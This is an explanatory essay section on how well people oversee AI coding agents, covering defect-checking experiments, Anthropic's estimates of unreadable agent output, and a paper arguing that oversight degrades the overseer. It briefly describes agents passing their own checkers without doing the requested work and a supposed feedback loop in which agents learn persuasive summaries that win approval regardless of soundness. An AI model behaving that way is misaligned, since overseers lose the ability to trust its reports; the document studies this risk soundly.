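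Tests are rarely perfect, particularly when the agent can see or write them. *Building to the Test* (2026) warns that if an agent can run its checker while it works, a passing score doesn't mean that the agent built what the user asked for. Similarly, a developer who approves a sensible plan knows that the agent proposed the right steps, but not whether it carried them out.

Developers depended most on the agent where they knew least. One had to trust the model on a software library they had never used. Another had shipped a feature in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". By contrast, a developer working on part of a larger system read and approved every line because colleagues would make decisions that relied on knowing exactly how it worked. These developers had similar general experience, but they differed in how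 well they knew the code in front of them and in the consequences of an error.

Reviewing also becomes harder when people no longer write the code themselves. Participants said they understood the agent's code less well than their own, and felt they had to reread all of it after each correction in case the agent had changed something else. In a survey reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 13 of 21 experienced users named subtle bugs that pass review as a leading concern, and 12 named losing their own understanding of the code. These studies record what people say they do and worry about. They included no planted errors or later audit, so they can't show how often a shortcut let a fault through.

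### Where checking breaks down

In a laboratory experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues recorded how programmers checked code with silent defects. This provides some of the evidence that the interviews lack. The table shows the main route to a fix, which accounts for 26 of the 28 defects that the programmers fixed.

| Step reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
| --- | --- |
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory test | 65 |
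| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

In almost every case, the programmer checked the agent's code. Most failures happened because they checked the wrong thing, for example by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent whether its code was correct. In one task, the agent wrote a billing function that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a cancelled charge wouldn't reveal this error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

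Better programmers caught more defects, perhaps because knowing which test to run is a skill. For the same reason, a reminder to "check carefully" seems inadequate. In the second half of the experiment, after seeing how their first solutions had done, programmers were no more likely to check than before. But they recognised 54% of the silent defects, up from 31%, largely because they chose better tests and understood the results.

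In five tasks, a programmer ran a test that exposed the defect but didn't realise what the result meant. A company therefore can't treat the existence of a good test as proof that the review was done well.

Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone on the repair, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent checking. Timing reviews may therefore be a less reliable way for an employer to spot poor ones than these averages suggest. Programmers' ratings of their own thoroughness were mildly informative when the researchers compared one person's ratings across tasks, but they didn't identify which people were generally more thorough.

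Some participants said they would have tried harder with more at stake. But they had only a short list of requirements and one function to inspect, far less than many developers now receive from an agent.

### More output than anyone can read

The volume of agents' work has grown quickly. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly code changes had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. At 400 lines an hour, a colleague would need 25 to 50 hours to review one week's changes. The paper also cites an experiment in which coding agents helped people complete a first task but left them with a weaker understanding of the code. When they had to extend the code without the agent, they lost most of their initial advantage.

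In October 2026, Anthropic described the same problem inside the company. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) write in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that human attention is the main limit on what agents can produce. They estimate that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents write. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the figures by department.

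| Department | Hours to read one week's agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

The estimate assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute. At that speed, an engineer reading for 40 hours would get through less than a tenth of the output. Even reading for all 168 hours in a week would not be enough to finish it.

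These figures are hours of possible reading, used as a proxy for how much people actually check. Nobody needs to read everything, since much of an agent's output consists of intermediate steps and abandoned attempts, and a good summary or a well-chosen test could replace many pages. But a lawyer may need an hour to verify a paragraph that takes 20 seconds to read, so the figures could be too low for work that does need checking.

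By August 2026, agents that staff ran interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. If employees had only supervised, they could have given each hour of agent work ten minutes of attention. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, puts the ratio in the research organisation at 19 to 1, which would leave about three minutes for each hour.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that agents spent 80% of session time waiting for a person. Agents wait when they need a decision about a dangerous command, but also when they have finished and the user is away, so the figure doesn't measure how much of their work needed checking. Waiting may even be a good sign, because it can mean that an agent stops for a person's decision instead of always carrying on alone.

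Agents also seem bad at showing which requests matter. Hochstein quotes an engineer who compared them to children who ask for help opening a juice box as urgently as they would for a bleeding finger. This problem is closer to the distraction in the flight simulations than to boredom, because the person has plenty to do and each request takes attention from the others.

Employees have responded by using agents to manage other agents, for instance by having one sort requests or review another's work. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the share of interactive sessions spent this way rose from 10% to 22%. This kind of management could direct people's attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong, as routing did in the fact-checking experiments. But a person who reads only what a reviewing agent flags will make an error of omission whenever that agent misses a mistake.

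According to the Korean summary, people later deleted or reversed agent-written code no more often than human-written code. That is some reassurance about quality, but people reverse faulty code only if they find the fault, and subtle faults can remain if colleagues barely read the code. Engineers were also making about five times as many code changes as in December 2025, so the same rate of faults per change would mean about five times as many faults. The report compares 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who hadn't, and they were not randomly assigned to these groups.

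Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays criticism in the Guardian from outside researchers, who questioned the motives behind the report and its framing shortly before Anthropic's expected stock-market listing. Anthropic sells the agents it describes, and saying that they outwork their employers could help to sell both the agents and the shares. The admission that staff can't read the output is less obviously good advertising, though "human attention is the bottleneck" also makes the agents sound fast. The reading estimates are simple enough to be credible as rough figures, but Anthropic's staff are unusually heavy users with unusually good access, so other companies shouldn't assume the same hours.

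### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this situation results partly from how developers design agents. They summarize their argument as "oversight degrades the overseer". The paper reports no new experiment, and some of its claims have much stronger evidence than others.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that users have to pursue their own goal while judging whether each of the agent's actions is safe. The agent produces plans, reasoning and reports faster than a person can follow, and it stops to request approval at times the user does not choose. After enough requests, people approve without paying attention. The paper also argues that people who stop doing the work lose the skill and understanding they need to judge it, and that people new to the field may never acquire them.

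The last part of the argument is that the decline reinforces itself. Suppose a tired user approves any plan with a confident, readable summary. If the developer treats approvals as evidence of good work and trains on them, the agent will learn to write such summaries whether or not the plans are sound, and the next user will be less likely to read past them. The same problem arises with raters who prefer persuasive wrong answers, but here the feedback comes from people who are just trying to get their work done.

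The claim about volume is the best supported. Anthropic's engineers can't read a tenth of what their agents write, and Dhanorkar's developers described relying on plans and tests because closer review took too long. But Passi is an author of both papers, so the interviews aren't independent support for the argument. The developers had also adapted their supervision as well as reduced it, moving much of it to the planning stage. How well this works depends on whether errors come from a bad plan or from bad execution of a good one.

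The evidence on approval fatigue is ambiguous. Users approved 93% of requests, which could mean either that they were inattentive or that the requests were reasonable. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which counts against the simplest version of the claim, that users become less attentive with experience. However, they may just have been interrupting the agent instead of refusing its requests.

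The records contain little evidence of skill loss, which is what the paper's slogan is mainly about. The Polish doctors are the closest case, but workload or a change in patients could explain their results. In another experiment, developers struggled to extend code they had written with an agent, which shows that they understood the code poorly but not that they had lost an ability. None of these studies repeatedly planted errors for the same supervisors over months of work, so none can show that supervising made them worse at it.

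The feedback loop is plausible but hasn't been demonstrated. Developers train models on human judgments, and people approve of fluent errors. But companies can also train on whether code works, whether customers complain or what an expert finds in an audit, and these signals would counteract the loop. To demonstrate the loop, a researcher would have to show that an agent's summaries became more persuasive without its work improving, and that users then caught a smaller share of its mistakes.

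Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people documents to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise while it runs. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. The child-welfare workers coped with a faulty tool because they had their own information and the authority to disagree. Many users of coding agents have that authority, but they get most of their information from the agent.

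That makes some of the paper's remedies more promising than others. It proposes that agents require explicit verification before consequential steps, group related changes for review, and show information that users can check independently. It also proposes that organisations give people breaks, have them practise without AI, and stop rewarding them for volume. Practice without AI would help if skills fade, and grouping changes would help even if they don't, but neither would have led Dissanayake's programmers to test a refund.

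The paper also recommends planting known errors, much as reliance drills do, and watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same. It acknowledges that this is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use it for other purposes and staff could learn to satisfy it without checking any better. Planted errors are more useful than review times, because a shorter review might mean that the supervisor has become careless or faster, or that the agent has improved, and a company can't tell which from the time alone.
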